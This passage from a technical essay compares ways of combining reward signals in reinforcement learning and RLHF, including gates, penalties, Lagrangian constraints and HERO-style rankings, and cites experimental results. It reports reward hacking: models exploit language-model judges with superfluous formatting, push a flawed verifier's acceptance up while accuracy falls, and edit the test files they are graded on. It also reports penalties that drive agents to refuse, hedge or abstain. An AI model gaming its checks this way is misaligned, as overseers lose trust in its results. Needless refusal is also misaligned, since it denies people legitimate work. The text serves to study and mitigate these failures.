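Using both signals was usually much better than using one, though corrections alone did as well in Alien. The last column shows results without the separate correction phase. Removing it made little difference in Seaquest and Alien, but in Hero the agent did worse than with either signal alone. With fewer labels, removing the phase cut the score in Boxing from 61 to 19 but slightly improved the average in Battlezone. Alternating between phases therefore seems to prevent occasional bad results more than it consistently improves scores.

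The Atari tests show little about conflicting signals. The labellers had trained on the same proxy, the sign of each change in the score, so both signals pointed towards the same goal. The highway tests are more relevant because Jiang and colleagues varied the proxy, and ICoPro approached the labeller's driving with proxies of different quality. ICoPro's results also held up well when up to a quarter of the corrections were replaced by random actions, and with half of them random the agent did significantly better than its labeller.

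A small study used 500 corrections from real people. In Pong, the agent scored 7.8, compared with −11.3 for an agent that only copied the corrections. It also learned to meet the ball with more of the paddle, as a person would, whereas the scripted labeller tended to use a corner. On the highway, where the proxy only penalised crashes, the agent learned to overtake at high speed. It crashed in 22% of its attempts, compared with 41% for copying alone.

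## Letting one signal limit another: gates, thresholds and vetoes

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one signal makes up for any loss on another. A designer who won't accept near misses in exchange for speed can rank the signals instead, using the first to rule out unacceptable behaviour and the second to choose among what remains.

Suppose the cart considers only routes with a preference score of at least 0 and takes the one that scores highest under the rule. Route A, at −2, is excluded. The rule gives B 3 points, C −10 and D 4.5, so the cart takes D, the route people want. The designer doesn't have to convert preference scores into the rule's points, but does have to choose a threshold, and a high one can exclude D. At a threshold of 1.2, only C passes, and the cart stands still. Above 1.5, no route passes.

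A threshold on a preference score also needs a reference point, because the score's zero point is arbitrary. If a retrained preference model adds 2 to every score, route A's score rises from −2 to 0 and the route passes. Requiring each route to score at least as high as a known good route, such as the expert's, avoids this problem.

### Gates and fixed penalties

A gate applies the requirement to each attempt separately:

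r = g · s

Here g is 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails, and s is the score from the other signal. The designer also chooses the reward for failing, which here is 0. In the cart example, this puts A below D, but standing still passes the gate and earns −10. A cart that hasn't yet learned to cross in time would do better to brush past someone, because failing the gate earns 0. For the gate to work as a veto, a failed attempt has to earn less than the worst attempt that passes.

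Multiplying graded scores gives a softer gate. Suppose one answer from a language model scores 0.9 for length and 0.1 for relevance, and another scores 0.5 for both. Their sums are equal, but their products are 0.09 and 0.25. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) compared adding and multiplying hand-designed features, which included length, relevance and a penalty for repetition. Multiplying gave a slightly higher win rate on a test of general instructions (37.2% against 36.2%). It also produced shorter answers (165 tokens against 199) with less repetition. Multiplying works only if the scores are never negative, because two penalties would multiply into a reward. If the cart runs out of time (−10) and also brushes past someone (−2), the product is +20.

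The third option is a fixed penalty P for each violation:

r = s − P · v

where v is 1 if a violation occurred and 0 otherwise. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) trains a language model this way, on correctness minus penalties for exploiting the reward. Mathematically this is still a weighted sum, and it works as a veto only if P is larger than anything the agent can gain by a violation.

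That limit is easy to calculate when the other scores have a fixed range. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) proposes such a reward for agents that answer questions about financial regulation. The reward is a weighted sum of two scores, minus a penalty if the agent broke a hard rule. The first score is the average of four program checks and lies between 0 and 1. The second is a language model's rating of how well the agent followed written principles and lies between 0.3 and 1. If both weights are 0.5, the sum before the penalty lies between 0.15 and 1, so a penalty above 0.85 puts every attempt with a violation below every attempt without one.

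### Constraints and their multipliers

A constraint applies to the average over many attempts. For the cart it would be

maximise J_rule(π) subject to J_preference(π) ≥ θ,

where θ is the threshold. The standard way to solve this is with a Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ that can't be negative:

L(π, λ) = J_rule(π) + λ · [J_preference(π) − θ]

Training looks for the policy that maximises L, while λ moves in the direction that lowers it:

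λ ← max(0, λ − η · [J_preference(π) − θ])

The step size η is small. While the policy falls short of the threshold, λ grows and the preference score gets more weight. When the policy exceeds the threshold, λ shrinks.

The table shows the cart's progress with θ = 0 and η = 0.05, assuming that the cart finds the best route for the current λ at every step. Routes B and C are never the best.

| Step | λ | A: 5 − 2λ | D: 4.5 + λ | Route taken | Next λ |
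|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | A | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 4.8 | 4.6 | A | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 4.6 | 4.7 | D | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 4.7 | 4.65 | A | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 | D | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 4.6 | 4.7 | D | 0.15 |

Steps 4 to 6 then repeat forever. The cart takes route A once in every three steps, and its average preference score is (−2 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0, exactly the threshold. This is the correct solution to the problem as stated, since taking route A some of the time raises the average under the rule from 4.5 to 4.67. But the cart brushes past someone in a third of its crossings, and if training stops after step 4, it may do so in all of them. Raising the threshold to 1 removes the mixture and leaves only D. A designer who cares about every crossing should probably use a gate.

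Some papers write down a Lagrangian and then keep λ fixed, which changes the method more than it may seem. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about shortening a language model's reasoning, starts from

min over λ, max over π of the average of [R_acc − λ · (C − b)],

where R_acc rewards accuracy, C is a cost of the answer and b is its limit. With λ fixed, the limit contributes only the constant λb, which has no effect on which policy is best. The model can exceed the limit as often as the extra accuracy pays for it. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also fixes its multipliers, and states plainly that the result is reward shaping and doesn't solve the constrained problem.

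*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes an early use of adaptive multipliers with language models. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on a preference model.) They combined several reward models, each covering one aspect of language quality and each a useful guide only up to a certain score. They found that these limits shift considerably with the correlation between the models. Their constraints therefore keep scores from going too high, whereas the cart's constraint sets a minimum. The cart's preference score also stops being a useful guide above 1, where the only way to score higher is to stand still.

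*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which tests the method with a single reward model, describes the objective as staying close to the starting model π₀ while the reward hits its target:

L(π, λ) = −KL(π ‖ π₀) + λ · [J_reward(π) − θ]

Dividing by a positive λ gives the usual objective of reward minus β times the divergence, with β = 1/λ. The method adjusts the strength of the penalty during training until the reward settles at θ. With several reward models, each has its own multiplier, which serves as its weight, so nobody has to set the weights.

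The drawback is that someone has to find the targets. The 2025 paper trains agents on the reward model without a penalty and plots their results on a more trusted "gold" model to see where a higher reward stops helping. This requires extra training runs and a better measure of quality than the reward model. Moskovitz and colleagues also offer a version that searches for the targets within a single run. They report that staying within the useful range improved the evaluation results.

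### Keeping every correct answer above every wrong one

In mathematics a program can check the final answer, so correctness is a natural candidate for the higher rank. But if the check only passes or fails answers, GRPO learns nothing from a question whose answers all pass or all fail, because each answer gets an advantage of zero. A learned model can still distinguish between those answers, so two methods use one to rank passing answers against each other and failing answers against each other, without letting it rank a failing answer above a passing one.

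The first comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, use

r = σ(0.5 · r_m) + (r_v − 1),

where r_m is the learned model's score and r_v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squashes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Correct answers therefore earn between 0 and 1, and wrong ones between −1 and 0. With a model score of 0, a correct answer earns 0.5 and a wrong one −0.5.

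The guaranteed gap is tiny, however. A correct answer with a model score of −10 receives a reward of 0.007, and a wrong one with a score of +10 receives −0.007. The correct answer still gets the higher reward, but training would favor it only slightly.

HERO, by Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, guarantees a wider gap. It splits the answers to one question into those the checker accepts and those it rejects, then rescales the model scores within each group. If u runs from 0 for the lowest model score in the group to 1 for the highest, then

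r = −a + 2a · u for a rejected answer,

r = 1 − b + 2b · u for an accepted answer.

Rejected answers earn rewards from −a to a, and accepted ones from 1 − b to 1 + b. These ranges overlap when a + b > 1, which the formula permits because a and b can each be as large as 1. With a = b = 0.6, the best rejected answer would earn 0.6 and the worst accepted one 0.4. Tao and colleagues use much smaller values, 0.05 for questions whose answers are easy to check and 0.1 otherwise.

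The next table applies both formulas to five invented answers to one question, next to a plain sum of model score and correctness.

| Answer | Model score | Plain sum | Qwen2.5-Math | HERO, a = b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | 7 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| Correct | 2 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | 7 | 7 | −0.03 | 0.1 |
| Wrong | 3 | 3 | −0.18 | 0.0 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 | −0.62 | −0.1 |

In the plain sum, the most convincing wrong answer ties with the best correct one. Both formulas prevent this, but HERO's rescaling is sensitive to outliers. If the wrong answer that scored 7 had scored 47, the one that scored 3 would fall from 0.0 to −0.08, almost level with the worst.

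The learned models in these systems score correctness rather than what people like. Yang and colleagues trained theirs with the Bradley–Terry formula, as is usual for preference models, but on pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong, according to a check of the final answer. The training data covered 618,000 problems with six answers each. The reward therefore combines two signals about correctness, one exact and one graded. The graded signal carries useful information. When it was used to pick the best of eight answers by the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 88.5%, compared with 87.1% for a majority vote among the eight and 83.6% for a single answer.

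Yang and colleagues evaluate finished models, so their results don't isolate the effect of the combined reward. Tao and colleagues compare HERO with each of its parts. They trained two models on sets of 2,000 mathematics problems whose answers were easy to check, hard to check, or half of each. The first figure in each table cell is the average accuracy on four tests with easily checked answers. The second is the average on two tests with hard-to-check answers, where a version of GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference.

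| Model and training problems | Checker alone | Learned model alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion, easy to check | 58.3 / 57.1 | 56.4 / 54.6 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, hard to check | 47.4 / 54.2 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, mixed | 56.1 / 58.9 | 55.1 / 54.0 | 58.8 / 64.1 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion, easy to check | 37.6 / 30.3 | 38.1 / 28.7 | 40.1 / 32.6 |
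| OctoThinker, 8 billion, hard to check | 34.6 / 27.8 | 35.4 / 30.9 | 41.0 / 34.6 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion, mixed | 35.4 / 28.2 | 35.6 / 30.1 | 40.2 / 33.2 |

HERO has the highest average in all twelve comparisons, beating the better of its two parts by 1.7 to 9.2 points, though it sometimes falls slightly behind on individual tests. For Qwen3 trained on the learned model alone, the results on all four easily checked tests are identical for hard and mixed problems, which suggests a copying error.

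A plain weighted sum did much worse than HERO. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the checker, it scored between 60.2% and 61.4% on HardVerify-Math, a test with answers that are hard to check. The checker alone scored 61.0% and HERO 73.2%. This is the best evidence here for ranking signals rather than adding them, but the comparison may understate how well a sum can do. Learned scores can run into the tens, and if they were added unscaled, even a weight of 0.1 on the learned score would let a ten-point difference outweigh a correct answer.

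Part of HERO's lead comes from another feature, which multiplies all rewards for a question by a larger factor when the model scores vary more. Without it, HERO reached 69.4% on the same test, 3.8 points lower. In GRPO's usual form this factor should have no effect, because standardising rewards within the group cancels any factor they share. The gain therefore either depends on a variant of GRPO or is chance, which is possible on a test of 250 problems.

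### When the checker rejects valid answers

The higher-ranked signal determines the outcome even when it is wrong. Tao and colleagues measured how often checkers make such errors, using 750 answers to problems in HardVerify-Math, many of which have answers in awkward formats. Three rule-based checkers accepted 10%, 39% and 68% of the valid answers and almost none of the wrong ones. The learned model, with a low acceptance threshold, accepted 92% of the valid answers but also 46% of the wrong ones.

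HERO gives little help to a valid answer that the checker rejects. Suppose the checker accepts two of four answers, which earn 1.05 and 0.95 with a = b = 0.05. It rejects the other two, one valid and one wrong. The reward model scores the valid one higher, so they earn 0.05 and −0.05. After GRPO standardises the rewards, the four advantages are +1.09, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. Training therefore makes the valid answer less likely, nearly as strongly as the wrong one. A weighted sum or wider bands could have prevented this, but would also reward convincing mistakes more. Tao and colleagues found that narrow bands were best for easily checked tasks, while somewhat wider ones (a of 0.1 or 0.2) helped on mixed tasks, where the checker rejects more answers.

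The damage also shows when the checker is used alone. After training on problems with hard-to-check answers, Qwen3 averaged 47.4% on the easily checked tests, slightly below the 48.2% it scored before reinforcement learning. But some of the training problems may simply be difficult, because Tao and colleagues selected them by whether generated solutions had failed the check.

One remedy is a better checker. When Tao and colleagues replaced the rule with a language model that compares each answer with the reference, Qwen3's average on the two tests with hard-to-check answers rose from 57.1% to 62.5%. This gain, achieved without any graded score, was more than half of HERO's lead over the rule. The change made no difference on the easily checked tests, and HERO stayed ahead on both kinds of test.

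If the checker rejects every answer to a question, only the learned model's scores distinguish the answers. The rewards then differ by at most 0.1 or 0.2, but standardising stretches these differences to the same size as any other group's, so the narrow band offers no protection. Training on the learned model alone can go badly wrong. On problems with answers that are hard to check, the model's average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on a mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and soon to almost nothing. Yang and colleagues largely avoid groups with no accepted answers by training only on questions for which an earlier model got between two and five of eight answers right.

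Despite these drawbacks, putting correctness first seems a sensible default where a reliable check exists. From practical experience, Verma also recommends a gate on correctness once an agent starts to exploit a reward with several parts.

### Sending each task to its own judge

Another way to avoid trading signals against each other is to use them on different tasks, as DeepSeek did in the last stage of R1. StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a more elaborate system for a 10-billion-parameter model that takes images and text.

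Tasks with a known answer go to verifiers. If the model must point at something in an image, a formula scores the answer by its distance from, or overlap with, the correct location. For other questions, a separate language model with 120 billion parameters compares the answer with the reference. It accepts equivalent expressions and unusual formatting to avoid rejecting valid answers, and it marks down correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning. A problem enters this part of the training only if four independent verification passes agree.

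Open-ended tasks go to a preference model, which is a language model that compares the answer with one from a stronger model, reasons about the two and gives a score. The stronger model's answer provides a reference point that a preference score alone lacks. Several penalties limit what this score can reward. Answering in the wrong language or with unjustified certainty lowers the reward. A fabricated reference or link sets the whole reward to zero, and this penalty acts as a gate if ordinary answers score above zero.

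StepFun trains its model for 600 rounds on verifiable tasks and then 300 on open-ended ones. It uses a further 500 rounds, again with verifiable rewards, to teach the model to combine several attempts at a problem. The finished model scored 87.7% on the 2025 AIME competition and 58.6% on version 2 of ArenaHard. The best model of similar size in the comparison, Qwen3-VL Thinking with 8 billion parameters, scored 62.9% and 47.3%. Training data and many other choices also contributed to these results, so they are weak evidence about the reward system alone.

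Routing works only if each task needs one kind of judgement. Suppose the cart's designer used the rule for trips through an empty room and the preference model whenever a person was present. With a person in the room, the cart would stand still, because nothing would reward it for arriving. A persuasive essay about a medicine poses a similar problem, because readers' preferences and factual accuracy both matter. StepFun's penalties cover some of these cases, but only those that somebody anticipated.

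### When a penalty teaches the agent to do nothing

The safest way to avoid a penalty is often to do nothing. Suppose the cart's designer subtracts 100 for brushing past someone. A skilled cart takes D and earns 4.5. A beginner that takes the same route but brushes past someone on one crossing in five averages 4.5 − 0.2 × 100 = −15.5, while standing still earns −10. Moving is better than standing still only if the chance of brushing past someone is below 14.5%. A cart that stands still gets no practice at steering around people, so that chance may never fall.

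Knox and colleagues' advice to start with a small penalty and raise it helps here. A Lagrange multiplier, λ, does something similar automatically, because it starts low and grows only while violations continue, but it fails if the threshold can't be met. With a threshold of 2, which none of the cart's routes meets, λ grows without limit, and the cart stands still permanently once λ passes 29.

For a language model, doing nothing means refusing, hedging or passing the question to a person. StepFun's gate on fabricated references could encourage this, since an answer without references never triggers it. Sarkar's reward discourages needless referrals. Each task has a label for whether the agent should refer it to a qualified person, and one of the four program checks compares the agent's decision with that label. With the weights of 0.5 from before, a needless referral lowers the reward by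 0.125. If the penalty for a violation is 1 and everything else is equal, the agent still gets a higher expected reward by referring any question where it sees more than a 12.5% risk of breaking a rule. Whether that is too cautious depends on how much harm a violation does in practice.

Sarkar has not yet shown whether such training works. Training on better answers halved the share of necessary referrals that the agent made in one pilot and doubled it in a second, nominally identical pilot. Each pilot had eight test tasks, only about two of which needed a referral, so one changed decision accounts for each result. Inaction also does not always come from a penalty. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports strategic abstention in legal models whose reward depended only on counts of citations, legal terms and words.

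A veto can also act after training, outside the reward. Sarkar's system blocks any answer that cites no regulation and refers the question to a person. In a 12-task test with a weak, untrained agent, this and related rules cut unsafe actions from four to one. The rules were never triggered in the pilots with language models, partly because the models cited a regulation in every answer.

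## How agents exploit a combined reward

A second or third signal protects against reward hacking when it gives a low score to behaviour that the first one overrates. For example, the rule ranks the cart's route A first, but the preference score for that route is low. Adding signals does not protect against behaviour that all of them overrate.

### Shared and independent errors

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) calculate how much averaging helps. They study language models and reward models that judge the same answer, but their arithmetic also applies to a rule, a preference model and a demonstration reward if each equals the true quality plus an error, on a common scale. This condition is a simplification, since the three usually measure different parts of what people want.

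Suppose that each of J signals has an error with standard deviation σ, and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has the variance

σ² · [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J.

For three signals, the standard deviation is σ · √((1 + 2ρ)/3). If the errors are independent, this is 0.58σ, a large improvement on a single signal. If their correlation is 0.8, it is 0.93σ. Adding more signals of the same kind would then hardly help, because even an unlimited number would only reduce it to 0.89σ.

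As an extreme case, suppose the cart has a route E that takes 10 seconds and brushes past a person no sensor records, perhaps because they are sitting below the scanner's beam. The rule gives the route 5 points for a fast crossing. Raters watch a replay built from the sensor data, so they see an empty room and like the clip as much as a clip of route D. Route E also runs close to the expert's path.

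| Route | Rule | Preference | Demonstration | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, new way | 4.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 4.0 |
| E, brushes past an unrecorded person | 5 | 1 | −0.6 | 5.4 |

Changing the weights can't fix this, because E scores at least as high as D on every signal. A gate on the preference score lets E through. A residual learned from raters can't correct for a near miss that they never see. The cart needs another source of information, such as a touch sensor on its side. Even a crude sensor would be enough if the reward subtracted more than 1.4 points, the gap between E and D, for contact.

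Designers might hope to notice such cases when the signals disagree, but disagreement is a poor warning. Afrin and Shihab show that, if the signals have no constant offsets from one another, the expected variance of the scores around their average is

σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J.

As the correlation rises, the signals agree more while the error of their average grows. Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If all three signals score an answer at 7, its true quality may be 7, or it may be 4 with a shared error of 3. Telling these cases apart requires an outside measure of quality, but random noise in that measure looks exactly like a shared error. They therefore suggest using two outside measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact program check and a separate judge.

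Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models reduced reward hacking, and that models from separate pretraining runs worked better together than models that differed only in their fine-tuning. Some kinds of hacking persisted because every model in the group made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of language-model judges gave a smoother reward than a single judge, but late in training the reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell, as it had with one judge.

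A hand-designed rule, preference comparisons and demonstrations should share fewer errors than three reward models, because they carry different kinds of information. But they often depend on the same sensors or people, so they can still share some errors. The measure of success can also have the same flaw as the reward, as it probably did for the robot that drove in a nail with the hammer's handle.

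### How optimisation finds the remaining errors

The typical size of errors in the combined reward is a poor predictor of the behaviour that training produces. Training selects behaviour that scores highly, and a score can be high because the behaviour is good or because the error is large and positive.

This is easiest to see when a program generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let v be the variance of the combined error. If large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, and the signals have no constant offset, then Afrin and Shihab prove that the score of the chosen answer exceeds its true quality by at most

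√(2v · ln K)

on average. For one signal with σ = 1, this limit is 2.1 with 10 answers and 3.7 with 1,000. Averaging three signals with independent errors brings the limit for 1,000 answers back down to 2.1. With a correlation of 0.8 it is still 3.5, about the same as for one signal and 400 answers.

Random error of this kind makes improvement slower but doesn't reverse it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent error, both normally distributed. When the proxy score rises, the expected true reward rises by the fraction

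Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(error)]

of that gain. If one signal's error varies as much as the true reward, half of the gain is real. Averaging three signals raises the fraction to three quarters with independent errors, but only to 54% with a correlation of 0.8. In neither case does the true reward fall, however hard the agent optimises.

In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it did fall. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, played the part of the true reward and labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller preference models on these labels and optimised language models against them. The gold score first rose and then dropped, while the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

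R = d · (α − β · d) when choosing the best of n answers,

R = d · (α − β · ln d) under reinforcement learning.

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast the errors overtake it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the first formula, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. It falls back to zero at d = 4, although that would take about 24 million answers.

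Larger preference models had a smaller β, so an agent could optimise against them further before the gold score fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the preference models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score reached at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

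They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers are usually better in the data, a preference model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The loopholes that Atari agents found in frozen preference models look like the same problem.

An obvious fix is to add a hand-designed term for length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a test of this on DPO and similar methods. The reinforcement-learning formula above fitted these methods well when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score. The length correction changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate. It didn't reduce overoptimisation, and the paper suggests the correction may have increased it, so other exploits evidently remained.

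How far an agent can safely optimise also depends on the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for this, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{ln M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is now the permitted KL divergence. They derive this from a simplified model in which a policy chooses among responses of random quality, and then test it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, preference models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

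The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain by only about 40%. This favors adding another source of information over collecting more labels, because the limit applies to a policy that learns about quality from comparisons alone.

Agents also overoptimise rule-based rewards, sometimes very quickly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a model with GRPO on a flawed program check, using only 320 sampled answers per run. The share of answers the check accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed this pattern.

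### Keeping the agent where the reward is accurate

A designer can also leave the reward as it is and discourage the agent from behaviour that the reward scores inaccurately. *Correlated Proxies* gives a theory of when this works. It defines a proxy as correlated if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero over the states and actions that a base policy produces. In the traffic simulation, average speed is correlated with the true reward under normal human driving, but the correlation breaks down when a car stops permanently on the ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

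The theory then guarantees that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares the two policies' occupancy measures. An occupancy measure μ(s, a) gives the share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted:

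χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1

Suppose r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the proxy gain is 0.9. The true reward then improves by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 ≈ 0.38. If r is 0.4 instead, the subtracted term rises from 0.6 to 0.92, which is larger than the proxy gain, so the formula no longer guarantees any improvement.

The formula suggests maximising the proxy return minus λ · √χ², with

λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²).

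If the proxy is the true reward plus an unrelated error, λ equals the standard deviation of that error, so the figures for averaging also apply here. Three signals need a penalty 0.58 times as strong as one signal does if their errors are independent, and 0.93 times as strong if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Computing r requires knowing the true reward, which nobody does in practice, so the strength of the penalty has to be guessed.

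The χ² penalty is much larger than the usual KL penalty for behaviour that is rare under the base policy. Suppose an agent spends half its time on something the base policy does 1% of the time. The KL divergence between their occupancy measures is 1.6, and √χ² is 4.9. If the base policy does it only 0.01% of the time, the KL divergence rises to 3.9 and √χ² to 50.

Comparing occupancy instead of single actions matters when small changes add up. An insulin controller may give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose may drift far outside the healthy range. An occupancy penalty takes those unusual glucose levels into account.

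The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. "Tomatoes" is the small grid world with the sprinkler. For a chatbot that gives single answers, a penalty on actions is the same as a penalty on occupancy.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
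| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, every agent ended up worse than the base policy. The occupancy penalty prevented this in all five tasks, although it produced little of the possible improvement in the epidemic task. These results use the best strength for each penalty, and a designer who can't measure the true reward might not find it.

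The program estimates this penalty with a discriminator like GAIL's, using the base policy's behaviour in place of an expert's. The penalty is in effect a demonstration reward, with the same blind spots. The cart's recorded states don't include the person on route E, so comparing occupancy can't reveal the danger.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a penalty that doesn't hold the agent near any base policy. Training maximises

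J_proxy(π) − γ · ‖∇J_proxy(π)‖²,

where γ here sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient ∇J shows how the average reward changes when the policy's weights change slightly. A large gradient often indicates a sharp peak, where very similar answers get very different scores. If true quality changes smoothly between similar answers, such a peak is probably an error in the reward. The penalty steers training towards flatter regions instead.

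Ackermann and colleagues tested this with three kinds of reward: a preference model, written rules, and a small language model acting as judge. The first two rows of the table give win rates against reference answers, and the remaining rows give accuracy on GSM8K.

| Reward and size of trained model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model, 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
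| Preference model, 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rules, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The gain was largest with the judge. Without a penalty, the trained models learned to exploit the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags. The win rates are weaker evidence, because GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences and judged the results.

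The rule-based reward in these tests was the sum of a term for the correct answer and a term for the right format. Ackermann and colleagues write that neither term is hackable on its own. Without a penalty, the smaller model concentrated on the format, which is easier to learn, and solved fewer problems. With the gradient penalty, it followed the format slightly less well but was more accurate. Combining signals can therefore make a reward hackable even when neither signal is hackable alone.

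Replacing the reference model during training, as DeepSeek did, seems to do more than weaken the KL penalty. In a summarisation test by Ackermann and colleagues, no fixed penalty did as well as regular replacements, which raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%. They suggest that long training between replacements also leads the model to flatter regions.

The gradient penalty has a limit, which the paper acknowledges. A reward can be wrong where it is flat, and the penalty may then even favour the error. If all the routes near the unrecorded person score about the same, small changes to route E barely affect its score, so the penalty doesn't steer the cart away from that route. The theoretical argument also assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose between discrete tokens.

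### When means count as ends

Small errors can still do great damage if the agent can collect the mistaken reward indefinitely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows this with a three-state example, adapted here to the cart. The cart earns 0 per step while it waits for a parcel, which arrives with a probability of 1% at each step. It loses 1 point per step for wear while carrying the parcel and earns 20 for delivering it, then waits again. If the cart delivers each parcel immediately, it averages 0.19 points per step.

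Now suppose the reward mistakenly gives 0.5 for each step spent carrying a parcel, since carrying is a sign of progress. Delivering promptly earns 0.20 per step, while keeping the parcel forever earns 0.5. The best policy under this reward is therefore never to deliver, which loses 1 point per step under the true reward, the worst possible result. Any reward above 0.2 for carrying has this effect, even though a delivery is worth a hundred times as much.

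This can happen when the agent can't reach the valuable state often but can stay as long as it likes in a state that is useful only as a step towards it. The paper proves that even slightly mixing immediate reward with expected future reward leads to the worst policy if the final reward is large and rare enough.

Preference models are prone to this because people judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen next. If someone prefers a clip that ends with the cart holding a parcel, the usual training method treats that as evidence that holding a parcel is good in itself. The paper proves that in the extreme case, where raters compare single steps and count all the future reward they expect, the learned reward equals that expected future reward plus a constant. More labels of this kind won't correct this error. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the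 top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

Adding a correct second signal may not fix the problem. Suppose the rule correctly gives −1 for carrying, the preference model gives 2, and both give 20 for a delivery. The average reward for carrying is still 0.5, so the cart keeps the parcel instead of delivering it. The sources may also share the error of rewarding carrying, since designers add rewards for intermediate steps and most of an expert's recorded states come before the goal is reached.

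Using the preference score as a potential would remove the incentive to keep the parcel, provided that the rule itself is right.

### Measuring hacking under mixed and single rewards

Few experiments directly measure whether a mixed reward leads to less hacking than a single one. The clearest is in *Right in the Right Way* (2026), where Damani, Puri and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to write short programs for arithmetic puzzles. The model also returned the file of tests, which it was supposed to leave unchanged. The training reward depended on whether the program passed the returned tests, so the model could earn it by editing them. A separate check with the original tests measured true success.

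Their mixed reward is

r = g · D,

where g is 1 if the program passes the returned tests and 0 otherwise, and D is a discriminator's estimate that the files came from the demonstrations. Another language model had written these demonstrations, and 10% of them tampered with the tests.

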